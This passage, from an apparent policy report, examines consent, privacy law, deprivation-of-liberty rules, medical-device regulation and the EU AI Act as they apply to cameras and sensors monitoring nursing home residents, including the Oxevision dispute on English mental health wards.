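This was a reasonable compromise, but it put the burden on the people who objected. A resident who wanted to avoid the cameras had to stay out of the dining room and hallways, and one with advanced dementia would have needed somebody to take her to the activity room. The team could blur faces and voices afterwards or, in extreme cases, remove a person from the film, but it could not stop the cameras from recording non-participants. Some people worried that outsiders might get hold of the footage before the team blurred it.

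For later filming, the researchers proposed adding a statement to the admission papers in which new residents and their families would declare that they did not object to periodic filming in shared spaces. They would still be free not to take part in the study. The statement would prevent late objections, but it would also make accepting the cameras a condition of admission.

### A resident's veto

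The SafelyYou study put cameras in bedrooms, where the intrusion is greater, and gave residents a clearer power to refuse. Bayen and colleagues report that the residents had severe cognitive impairment, so a legally authorised representative, usually the next of kin, had to give consent. The researchers also explained the study to each resident and left out anyone who gave any verbal or nonverbal sign of not wanting the camera, even if the representative had consented. Residents could withdraw in the same way at any time.

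The cameras stayed visible and recorded no sound. Each bedroom door had a sign about the recording. Such signs may stigmatize residents, but without them visitors may learn about the camera only after it has filmed them.

Only 66 of the 193 residents (34%) took part. The study doesn't report how many of the other 127 refused, had relatives who refused, or never answered, so 34% is not an acceptance rate. Still, the study shows that a system can run in a home where most bedrooms have no camera.

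The veto is also weak when a resident does not recognise the camera. Bayen and colleagues call the resident's part in the process assent, but a woman who mistakes the camera for a smoke alarm has no reason to object to it. Her silence is weaker evidence of assent than a nod after someone has shown her the camera's picture on a screen.

Research studies should exclude anyone who shows any sign of refusal, since they can find other participants. In ordinary care, the same rule could deprive a resident of an alarm she needs because she waved the camera away once in a bad mood. The home could remove the camera that day and offer a less intrusive sensor once she is calm. It should not keep asking about the camera until she gives in.

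### People the form does not cover

A roommate has as much claim to the bedroom as the resident who needs monitoring, so the home must ask for her consent separately, and her refusal should rule out any sensor that records her. If each resident had a 34% chance of getting a camera, as in the Californian homes, and roommates' answers were independent, both would accept in only about 12% of shared rooms. A sensor strip under one resident's mattress avoids most of this problem. Masking half of a camera's picture is less reliable, because the roommate will eventually walk through the unmasked half.

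A visiting child can't consent, and the parent who brings him may not know there is a camera. The SafelyYou software looked for anyone with a body part other than their feet on the floor, so a grandson playing on the carpet could set off an alarm and have a clip of himself saved on the home's server. A two-hour off switch, like the one suggested for couples, would prevent this with little risk while somebody is with the resident.

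An agency nurse often learns about the monitoring only when she arrives for a night shift, too late to refuse the shift without leaving the home short-staffed. The CareMedia home told its agencies about the filming in advance and asked them to send only people without serious objections. This gave agency nurses warning, but those who objected lost the work, whereas permanent staff could move to another unit. A home with several units could offer agency nurses the same choice.

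Consent is hardest to handle when a resident wanders into a monitored room. Nobody has asked him or his family, he may not be able to read the sign on the door, and the camera will film him if he lies down on the bed there. Blocking him out of the footage automatically would require software that recognises him, which means collecting more data about him without his consent. If he falls, staff should help him as they would anyone else. Afterwards they can write down what happened, tell his family that a camera recorded it, and delete the clip unless somebody needs it to treat him or investigate the fall.

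### Opt-in, opt-out or the whole building

The form's default matters because many people never answer. In an invented home with 60 residents, 20 residents or their proxies say yes, 10 say no and 30 don't reply:

| Design | What happens without an answer | Residents monitored | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | The sensor stays off | 20 | Leaves out residents with nobody to reply for them |
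| Opt-out | The sensor goes on | 50 | Treats an unopened letter as agreement |
| Whole building | The sensor is on for everyone | 60 | Overrides the 10 who refused |

CareMedia's experience shows that silence is poor evidence of whether a family consents. If the team had treated absence from the evening meetings as agreement or refusal, it would have misread families who were happy to talk on the phone. A home can reduce the number of people who don't respond by calling them, so it matters less whether it treats silence as consent or refusal.

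Whole-building designs are common in corridors and dining rooms because unanimous consent is unlikely there. If each representative had a 15 in 16 chance of agreeing, as in the CareMedia unit, all 16 would agree only about 36% of the time (0.9375¹⁶). CareMedia in effect used a mixed design. Its cameras recorded everyone in the filmed areas, but the researchers could study only those with consent and had to make everyone else unrecognisable.

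Opt-in is the better default for bedrooms, since each room's sensor can be switched on separately. But opt-in favours residents with attentive families. A resident with no relatives may need a fall alarm more than anyone, and the home should find an independent person to help decide for them instead of leaving the consent form blank.

### The Oxevision dispute

The use of Oxevision on mental health wards in England has shown what can go wrong when a provider presumes consent. The system, made by LIO (formerly Oxehealth), uses an infrared camera in the patient's bedroom to measure pulse and breathing and alert staff to unusual activity. Staff can also press a button to see 15 seconds of live video. Half of England's mental health trusts have used Oxevision, according to Hits Radio's *Controversial cameras for monitoring mental health patients subject of inquiry*.

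In spring 2026, the health service ombudsman partly upheld a complaint about a ward in Essex from a patient known as Miss B, as Williamson (2026) reports in *‘Creepy’ Bedroom Surveillance Tech a ‘Clear Legal Risk’ for NHS Trusts*. The NHS trust had not asked for her consent to the camera system, had told her too little about it, had not turned the camera off when she asked, and had kept poor records of its use. The ombudsman found that these failings had worsened her anxiety and fear, and told the trust to pay her £925.

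Other patients chose to sleep in the bathroom or corridor, according to *Do remote monitoring systems compromise patients' rights?*. One told Novara Media's *NHS Trust Spent Millions on Controversial ‘Spy Camera’ Tech* (2026) that staff treated her as unreasonably difficult when the camera distressed her. The mother of Sophie Alderman, a patient who died in 2022, told Hits Radio that there was no clear record that her daughter had understood or agreed to the camera, although her illness included a fear of being spied on. These accounts show that cameras may do the most harm to people whose illness makes them afraid of cameras, which could include nursing home residents with paranoid delusions. The accounts come from people who complained or campaigned, so we can't tell from them how common such distress is.

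The Essex trust, EPUT, admitted to the Lampard Inquiry, a public inquiry into deaths under its care, that staff had relied on patients' "implicit consent" and that it should have done better. Under the trust's earlier procedure, the clinical team decided whether to disable the system in a patient's room. After the ombudsman's decision, the trust considered pausing the system altogether but kept it with new controls, according to *Lampard Inquiry July 2026 hearings about vision based monitoring (Oxevision/LIO)* (2026), an account by the campaign group Stop Oxevision that draws on the trust's board minutes. The camera now stays off unless the patient gives informed consent.

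LIO replies that unmonitored bedrooms put vulnerable patients in severe danger. It told Williamson that the system had flagged 935 ligature incidents and 436 incidents of self-harm on EPUT's wards. These figures matter if the alerts brought help that would otherwise have come too late, but a count of alerts can't show how often that happened. It is also unclear from the figures why staff could not have asked the patients first.

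East London NHS Foundation Trust, which uses Oxevision only in seclusion rooms, has a better argument for not seeking consent. According to the Lampard Inquiry's *Summary of Oxevision Comparator Trust Evidence* (2026), the trust said that patients there are often too unwell to discuss it, and that trying could delay safety monitoring and add to their distress. This is persuasive for an emergency, but much less so for a bedroom where someone lives for months, because staff will be able to ask on a calmer day.

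The same Lampard Inquiry paper shows that an opt-in rule doesn't ensure valid consent. North East London NHS Foundation Trust began using the system without asking patients for consent, and clinicians decided whether it was safe to grant a patient's request to turn it off. By October 2023 the trust's procedure was to use the system only if patients opted in, except in seclusion rooms and similar settings. But in July 2025 the trust's review found little evidence that consent was fully informed, voluntary and free from coercion, and recommended ending the system's use in all bedrooms. Oxford Health has used an opt-in rule since it first installed the system, which was due to be in 25 of its 26 mental health wards by June 2026. An opt-in rule evidently doesn't stop a trust from installing the cameras widely, though the paper doesn't give the number of Oxford patients who agree to turn them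 on.

NHS England's *Principles for using digital technologies in mental health inpatient treatment and care*, published in February 2025, say that staff should always ask patients with capacity for consent rather than presume it, and should never apply a technology to a whole ward as a blanket measure. For a patient without capacity, staff should seek consent from someone with legal authority to give it. If nobody has that authority, they should make and record a decision in the patient's best interests, involving family, carers or an advocate as appropriate. They must reassess capacity when the patient's condition changes and, if the patient regains it, ask for the patient's consent before continuing.

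The guidance covers wards for older adults but not care homes, and critics doubt it will change much even where it applies. NSUN, a network of people who have used mental health services, calls it vague and says it appeals to trusts without obliging them to act. A February 2025 update to Rethink Mental Illness' *Our position on Oxevision, the new monitoring system in mental health units* (2023) says trusts should pause the system until they can show they follow the principles in practice. Some trusts have tightened their rules. RDaSH's *Vision based patient monitoring system (VBPMS) policy*, for instance, requires explicit consent before staff activate the camera. In October 2026 lawyers for bereaved families urged the inquiry to recommend suspending Oxevision on psychiatric wards across England, according to EconoTimes' *Families Urge Essex Deaths Inquiry to Recommend Oxevision Suspension*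 (2026).

The dispute is strong evidence against presuming consent from people who can answer. It is weaker evidence against the proposal by Lahr and colleagues, who would presume consent only for people with dementia who can't decide, and who prefer sensors that don't produce recognisable pictures. But the proposal still depends on staff checking who can decide and noticing when someone objects, and the Essex staff did not reliably do either. Rachel Harger, a solicitor for Stop Oxevision, also told Williamson that patients can give meaningful consent only to something that is clinically justified.

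A nursing home could use the record that NHS England wants in each patient's care plan. It covers the technology, the reason for using it, when and how staff will use it, and what happens to the data. It also covers what staff told the patient or family, how they reached the decision, when they will review it and how the patient can withdraw. The patient, or whoever acts for them, gets a copy. Mr Ames's copy should fit on one page and start with the name of the carer who can switch the sensor off that night.

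## Meeting the legal rules

Consent from Mr Ames, or from somebody entitled to decide for him, isn't enough to make a sensor lawful. The home also has to check who may install the device, on what basis the home may process the data, whether the monitoring restricts his liberty, and whether the software is a regulated product. The answers differ between countries, and two of them changed in the summer of 2026.

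### Who may install a device?

In the United States, most rules on cameras in residents' rooms are state laws written for families who suspected neglect or abuse. The National Center on Elder Abuse (NCEA, 2020) counted nine states whose laws permit such cameras if the resident and any roommate consent: Illinois, Kansas, Louisiana, Minnesota, Missouri, New Mexico, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Virginia, Ohio and Connecticut now have similar rules, so the total is at least 12. Legislators in Florida and Arizona introduced further bills in 2026.

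Virginia's rules are typical. Under the Virginia Administrative Code's *Electronic monitoring in resident rooms*, the resident must sign a written request, or a legal representative must if the resident has been legally deemed incompetent. The facility needs informed consent before anybody installs or uses a monitoring device, and it keeps that consent in the medical record. A resident who shares a room also needs the roommate's written consent to visual recording. The Code of Virginia lets residents attach conditions to their consent, verbally or in writing. A Florida bill from 2025 would have given roommates a similar power, according to an analysis by the Florida House of Representatives.

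In every state, federal law also gives residents of nursing homes certified for Medicare or Medicaid a right to personal privacy. The right covers their rooms, medical treatment, personal care, visits and phone calls. It doesn't forbid cameras, but a home that installs one has to explain how it protects a resident's privacy while she is being washed or talking to her son. Assisted living communities are generally outside these federal rules, so residents there depend more on state law and their contracts.

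England has no single statute on cameras in care homes, according to the trade guide *CCTV in care homes*. The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects care services, neither recommends nor prohibits them. Under CQC's *Using surveillance in your care service*, surveillance used to keep people safe or monitor their wellbeing counts as care, so it must meet the same regulations as the provider's other care. The provider must tell everyone affected, and in some circumstances it needs their consent. Hidden cameras are likely to be appropriate only in rare cases, for a pressing reason and a short time. CQC says it has no power to authorise hidden cameras in residential areas.

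American laws on cameras in nursing homes deal with monitoring by residents' families rather than by the home itself. In England, rules on good care and data protection apply to any monitoring device a home buys.

### Why family-camera laws fit whole-building systems badly

A family uses a camera to monitor staff on behalf of one resident. *Nursing Home Monitoring Laws* (Levy, 2019) starts from a Minnesota dispute over a camera in the room of a resident, Mary Ann Papp. Levy considers whether the intimacy of care, the shared space and employees' own privacy count against such recording. In a facility-wide system, by contrast, the home owns the equipment and could record residents more closely than anyone else.

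According to NCEA, the state laws cover consent, notices, costs, access to recordings, and penalties for obstructing or tampering with a camera. Some of these rules, such as a roommate's right to refuse and the requirement for a notice, make as much sense for a vendor's depth camera as for a webcam installed by a resident's daughter.

Other parts carry over badly:

- **Who asks.** The laws assume that the resident or her family starts the process. When the home proposes the system, a signature on a "request" form may only record that somebody handed her the form.
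- **What counts as a device.** The Florida bill covers video cameras and audio recorders. A radar unit or bed strip records neither pictures nor sound, so a law like this may not reach it.
- **What happens to the data.** Rules on access to recordings don't help much when the system deletes its images and keeps a year of bathroom times.
- **Who pays.** Virginia lets a facility charge a resident up to $10 a month for costs associated with the device. That is reasonable for a consumer camera, which Healthcare Facilities Today's *Minnesota law to allow surveillance cameras in senior homes* puts at under $200. A sensor system can cost more than $1,000 a year, so $120 would cover only a small part of it.

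These laws let residents use cameras even when the home is reluctant. They don't permit the home to install whatever it likes, and a system they don't mention may still need consent. Until states write rules for such systems, a cautious home can treat the family-camera procedure as a minimum and add its own limits on data retention, vendor access and new uses.

### On what basis may the home process the data?

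In Europe, a nursing home needs a legal justification for monitoring residents before it starts. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the UK kept in largely the same form after leaving the EU, requires a lawful basis for any processing of personal data. It also prohibits processing certain sensitive data unless an exception applies. This includes data about a person's health or sex life, and biometric data used to identify somebody uniquely.

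Monitoring data can easily fall into one of the GDPR's special categories. A fall alert concerns health, and so does a count of bathroom visits that a nurse uses to look for an infection. Leaving out pictures doesn't exempt a system from the GDPR. A stick-figure skeleton may already be health data if it shows a limp, and it becomes special-category biometric data when software uses it to tell one resident from another.

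One exception is explicit consent, and another allows processing that is necessary to provide health or social care, under a duty of professional secrecy. Many homes will find the care exception more suitable, because consent under the GDPR must be free and a resident who depends on the home may not feel able to refuse. But that exception doesn't entitle the home to put a camera in the room of a competent resident who has said no. It also covers only processing necessary for her care, so the vendor needs a separate legal basis to train its software on her clips for its own benefit.

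A data protection impact assessment is compulsory when processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk, as continuous monitoring of frail people in their bedrooms very likely does. The assessment describes the processing, explains why it is necessary, and sets out the risks and the measures against them. CQC expects services that use CCTV to have a completed assessment to show it, because many of them are people's homes. These services must also register with the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator.

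In 2020 Sweden's data protection authority fined the municipality of Gnosjö 200,000 kronor (roughly €20,000) over a camera in the bedroom of a resident in a home for people with disabilities. It found that the municipality had no legal basis for such intrusive monitoring, had not done an impact assessment, and had not given clear enough information about the camera. The Catalan authority that penalised a residential centre over cameras in certain rooms also concluded that less intrusive measures existed. Both decisions suggest that a general wish to keep people safe is not enough to justify such monitoring, though neither rules out every bedroom sensor.

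### HIPAA and state privacy laws

The United States has no federal equivalent of the GDPR. Its main health privacy law, HIPAA, applies to health insurers and to providers that send certain transactions, such as insurance claims, electronically. It also applies to companies that handle patient data for them. HIPAA therefore covers a nursing home that bills Medicare and the vendor that stores its video clips of falls. The two must have a contract limiting what the vendor may do with the data, and both must keep the data secure.

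HIPAA leaves three large gaps for monitoring:

- A covered home may use health information for treatment, payment and its own operations without the patient's authorisation. The law therefore controls where the data go more than whether the home collects them.
- An assisted living community that takes only private payment may not be covered at all.
- The law doesn't apply to a daughter who buys a camera and stores the video in her own account.

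The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead customers about privacy or fail to secure their data, as it did with Verkada. However, it usually acts after the harm has occurred.

State biometric laws fill some of the gaps. Illinois requires a private company to give notice and obtain a written release before it collects a fingerprint, a voiceprint or a scan of face geometry. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. The law exempts information captured from a patient in a health care setting. In 2023 the state's supreme court held that health workers' biometric data can also be exempt when an employer collects it for treatment, payment or operations.

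Those exemptions don't clearly cover visitors. Software that recognises residents by face has to examine every face in the corridor, including visitors'. A home in Illinois would need releases even from people visiting briefly, or a system that doesn't scan faces. The Illinois list doesn't include gait, so identifying people by how they walk may fall outside the statute even though it serves the same purpose.

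Washington's My Health My Data Act covers much of the consumer health data that HIPAA doesn't, and its definition of biometric data includes gait patterns that contain identifying information. A private-pay community in Seattle could therefore need consent for a sensor's data, while one using the same sensor in a state without such a law might not.

### When does monitoring restrict liberty?

English law on deprivation of liberty changed abruptly on 2 June 2026.

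Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, staff may care for a person who lacks capacity if they act in her best interests and consider less restrictive options. Any restraint, which includes restricting her movement even when she doesn't resist, must be necessary to prevent harm and proportionate to that harm. If the arrangements deprive her of liberty, a care home needs authorisation under the Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards, which involve outside assessors and a representative for her.

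From 2014 the courts used an "acid test" from the *Cheshire West* case. A person who lacked capacity to consent to her care arrangements was deprived of her liberty if she was under continuous supervision and control and not free to leave. It made no difference whether she was happy there. Under that test, a sensor that followed a resident around the clock was evidence of continuous supervision.

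A seven-member Supreme Court unanimously overruled *Cheshire West*. *The Attorney General for Northern Ireland's Reference (Deprivation of Liberty)* (Kelly, Butler-Cole and Ruck Keene, 2026) explains that judges and assessors now weigh the type, duration, effects and manner of the restrictions, and that no single factor is decisive. They compare the situation with the clearest case of lost liberty, a prison cell. The court described locking a care home's doors to stop vulnerable residents wandering into the street as a "fairly limited" restriction. A person who lacks legal capacity can also give valid consent to her situation if she has a basic understanding of it and shows that she accepts it.

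A bed sensor that brings a carer to walk with Mr Ames is very unlikely to deprive him of his liberty under this approach. The answer could be different if the carer puts him back to bed every time and he pushes her away. The Department of Health and Social Care's *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026) lists pushing staff away and trying to leave among the signs of objection, and tells homes to refer doubtful cases to the local authority. Sedation can suppress an objection, so a home that responds to agitation alerts with drugs can't treat the resident's silence as agreement.

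Monitoring records may help a resident who wants to leave the home. If a door sensor records her at the exit 20 times in a week, those records are evidence of what she wants, and a manager who files them under "wandering" overlooks their legal significance.

The first reported case to apply the new test to a care home resident under the safeguards shows how important it is to meet the person. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Experiencing the ‘necessary element’ of coercion* (2026) describes TW, who moved into a care home after being detained in hospital. An experienced assessor concluded that the home was not depriving her of her liberty, but had been unable to engage with her. A log of quiet nights would not have made up for that. The council's social worker thought the assessor had not fully understood TW's situation, and the council took a neutral position in court. The judge noted TW's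 repeated objections to the placement, even though she directed them mainly at people outside the home. He also held that the court must decide the question for itself instead of reviewing the council's decision.

The charities that intervened in the Supreme Court called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty*. Their worry is reasonable when it comes to monitoring, because an authorisation used to bring an independent person into the home who could ask why there was a camera, and the government expects the number of authorisations to drop significantly. The court accepted that regular outside review was an understandable aim but held that it did not justify stretching the definition of deprivation of liberty.

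Residents without an authorisation still have a right to respect for private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Article 8 protections after AGNI* (2026) describes a judgment about twin sisters who were not deprived of their liberty. Their lawyer argued that the council should not be the only body assessing restrictions it had imposed. The judge rejected the argument for a further independent safeguard because the Mental Capacity Act and the Care Act already provide for care planning, regular review and advocates. This makes the home's own review date more important for a monitored resident than it was before June.

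### Dutch, Australian and American rules on restriction

The Dutch Care and Compulsion Act, in force since 2020, deals with monitoring more directly. It covers people with dementia or an intellectual disability, and lists supervision among the measures that can count as involuntary care. A sensor that Mr Ames accepts is ordinary care. If he resists it, the home may continue only if the sensor is needed to prevent serious harm, nothing less intrusive will work, and the home follows a set procedure. Professionals from more than one discipline must discuss the measure, and the care plan can include it for up to three months at first. Extending it requires further expert advice, eventually from outside the organisation.

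This is a good model for sensors because the resident's resistance triggers it, rather than an abstract comparison with a prison cell. Like the veto in the SafelyYou study, it offers little protection to a resident who doesn't recognise the sensor.

Australian aged care law recognises five types of restrictive practice: chemical, environmental, mechanical and physical restraint, and seclusion. A provider may generally use one only as a last resort, in the least restrictive form and for the shortest time, with informed consent and a behaviour support plan. Surveillance is not a separate type, although law reformers have warned that it may be restrictive.

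Equipment can also restrict residents by accident. Dementia Australia's *Review into technology and closed-circuit television in aged care* (2022) points out that a black sensor mat may look like a hole in the floor to a resident with dementia, who may then be afraid to get out of bed. In Australia, a measure is environmental restraint only if its primary purpose is to influence behaviour, which wasn't why staff put down the mat. If they notice that she won't cross it but decide to leave it there, that defence becomes much weaker. Dementia Australia wants national rules on surveillance technology in aged care, and it warns that a waiver signed on admission may not reflect what a resident wants later.

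Comparable rules apply in American nursing homes, where federal regulations prohibit staff from using physical restraints for discipline or convenience. Under the manual for federal inspectors, an alarm may count as a restraint if it makes a resident afraid to move in case it goes off. Because the test is how the device affects the resident, a silent alert to a carer's phone is less likely to count as a restraint than a buzzer beside the bed.

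### Is the software a medical device?

Whether a product counts as a medical device depends mainly on what the manufacturer intends it to do, as shown by its instructions and advertising. A depth camera sold to alert staff when a resident is on the floor could be a general safety alarm, but the same camera could be a medical device if the vendor promises that it will detect early Parkinson's disease from the way a resident walks.

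In the EU, software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa or higher, so an independent body has to assess it before sale. The same applies to medical software that monitors physiological processes such as breathing. Manufacturers can certify most lower-risk devices themselves. The UK has its own device regulations, which also depend on the device's intended purpose.

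US rules put one common sensor, the bed-patient monitor, in the lowest risk class, and it doesn't need the regulator's clearance before sale. The monitor is a battery-powered device under a mattress that signals when a patient tries to leave the bed. Its classification doesn't automatically cover ceiling cameras, and software that analyses medical images or signals to support a diagnosis faces stricter rules.

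Monitoring systems are regulated more lightly when their makers claim less for them, so a home should compare the sales presentation with the instructions. If the salesperson promises early warning of infections but the manual is marked "not for medical use", the home is relying on a claim that nobody has assessed.

### Which functions could be high-risk under the EU AI Act?

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes two ways an AI system can be high-risk under the AI Act. The system can be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product needs a third-party assessment. A class IIa medical device would normally qualify. A system can also be high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III of the act, which includes several uses that involve biometric data.

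The Commission's examples don't include a care home, but some come close. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) treat software that sorts patients into early and advanced stages of disease by their gait as high-risk. They also include a police body camera that flags "aggressive posture", because the software infers anger. By contrast, the European Commission's *Biometrics* page places thermal cameras that merely detect human presence outside the high-risk category. Applied to the functions of monitoring products, those examples and the text of the act suggest the following:

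| Function | Likely status under Annex III | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Alerting staff that somebody is on the floor | Not high-risk | Detects presence and position, without identifying anyone |
| Naming residents by face or gait as they pass a camera | High-risk | Identifies people at a distance without their active involvement |
| Grouping residents by stage of decline from their gait | High-risk | Infers health from biometric data |
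| Reporting that a resident pushed somebody | Probably not high-risk | Detects a visible movement |
| Reporting that a resident is angry or about to hit out | High-risk | Infers an emotion or intention |
| Reporting pain or fatigue | Not emotion recognition | Detects a physical state |
| Rating carers by how long they spend in each room | High-risk | Monitors performance at work |

The guidelines are still a draft, so any row could change. The distinction between detecting a push and inferring anger will be the hardest to apply. An autoencoder that flags unusual video doesn't infer an emotion, but if the vendor labels its output "agitation", the system starts to resemble the Commission's example of aggressive posture. A wristband that infers distress from a resident's pulse is closer still to emotion recognition, since the draft's definition includes a smartwatch that infers mood from heart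 rate.

Having a nurse check each alert doesn't change the classification. Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare* explains that the act requires human oversight of high-risk systems and that such oversight doesn't remove a system from that category.

Annex III also covers software that prioritises emergency services, which could include some fall alerts. The European Commission's examples include software that ranks calls to the emergency number 112. A message to the night carer's phone is probably outside that use, but software that decides which resident gets an ambulance first at a vendor's call centre would be much closer to it. The Commission also treats software that allocates limited home-care hours as high-risk, so a log's legal status could change if a public authority used it to decide who gets care.

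### How far does the emotion-recognition ban reach?

The ban on AI that infers emotions applies only in the workplace and in education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons (Global Workplace Law & Policy, *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, 2025). A care home is a workplace for its carers but not for its residents, so software that infers anger only in residents is allowed, though probably high-risk.

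But carers and residents share the same rooms, so a dining room camera that scores everybody's mood also infers the emotions of staff at work. The vendor might rely on the safety exception, but a manager who used the scores to identify carers who seemed irritable would find it very hard to rely on that exception. The home should require software that ignores staff, which again raises the problem of telling people apart without identifying them.

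### The dates now in force

The ban on emotion recognition at work has applied since February 2025. The rules for high-risk systems were due in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July through European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives the new dates:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency duties |
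| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The transparency duties already require organisations that use emotion recognition to inform the people exposed to it. A home in the EU that runs such a detector must therefore tell residents, staff and visitors, even though the vendor has another year before the stricter rules apply. Providers and users of AI must also take measures to help their staff understand it, although the amended act no longer requires a particular level of knowledge.

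Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes a grace period for systems already on the market. A home that signs a five-year contract in 2027 could therefore end up with a product that the high-risk rules don't cover. The home can guard against this by requiring compliance with those rules in the contract.

### One depth camera in Virginia and England

The example here is again the woman in Room 12, with her ceiling depth camera, its fall alerts and the data plan set out earlier. In this version, the home proposed the system, and the software doesn't try to identify her or assess her gait.

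| Question | Nursing facility in Virginia | Care home in England |
|---|---|---|
| Who may install it? | State rules assume that she asks for it. The home should still get her signed request and informed consent, and respect her federal right to privacy. | The home may, if it tells everyone affected, respects her decision and meets CQC's standards of care. |
| On what basis may the home process the data? | HIPAA allows use for her treatment if the home is covered. The vendor needs a contract. | The exception for health or social care probably applies. The home needs an impact assessment and ICO registration. |
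| Does it restrict her liberty? | It could count as a restraint if fear of the alarm keeps her in bed. | Almost certainly not by itself. Staff responses she objects to could change that. |
| Is the software regulated? | It depends on the vendor's medical claims. | It depends on the vendor's medical claims. The EU AI Act doesn't apply to a purely domestic system. |

The two homes could install the same equipment but keep different records. The English manager has to justify the camera in writing before switching it on. The Virginian manager needs the right signatures but has no general duty to explain why a bed strip wouldn't have been enough.

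Either home may have to repeat its legal checks after a small change. If the woman in Virginia gets a roommate, the home should switch the camera off until the roommate consents in writing. If the English vendor adds a gait score in a software update, the home has to revise its impact assessment and check whether the camera now counts as a medical device. Both contracts should therefore require the vendor to deliver new functions switched off.
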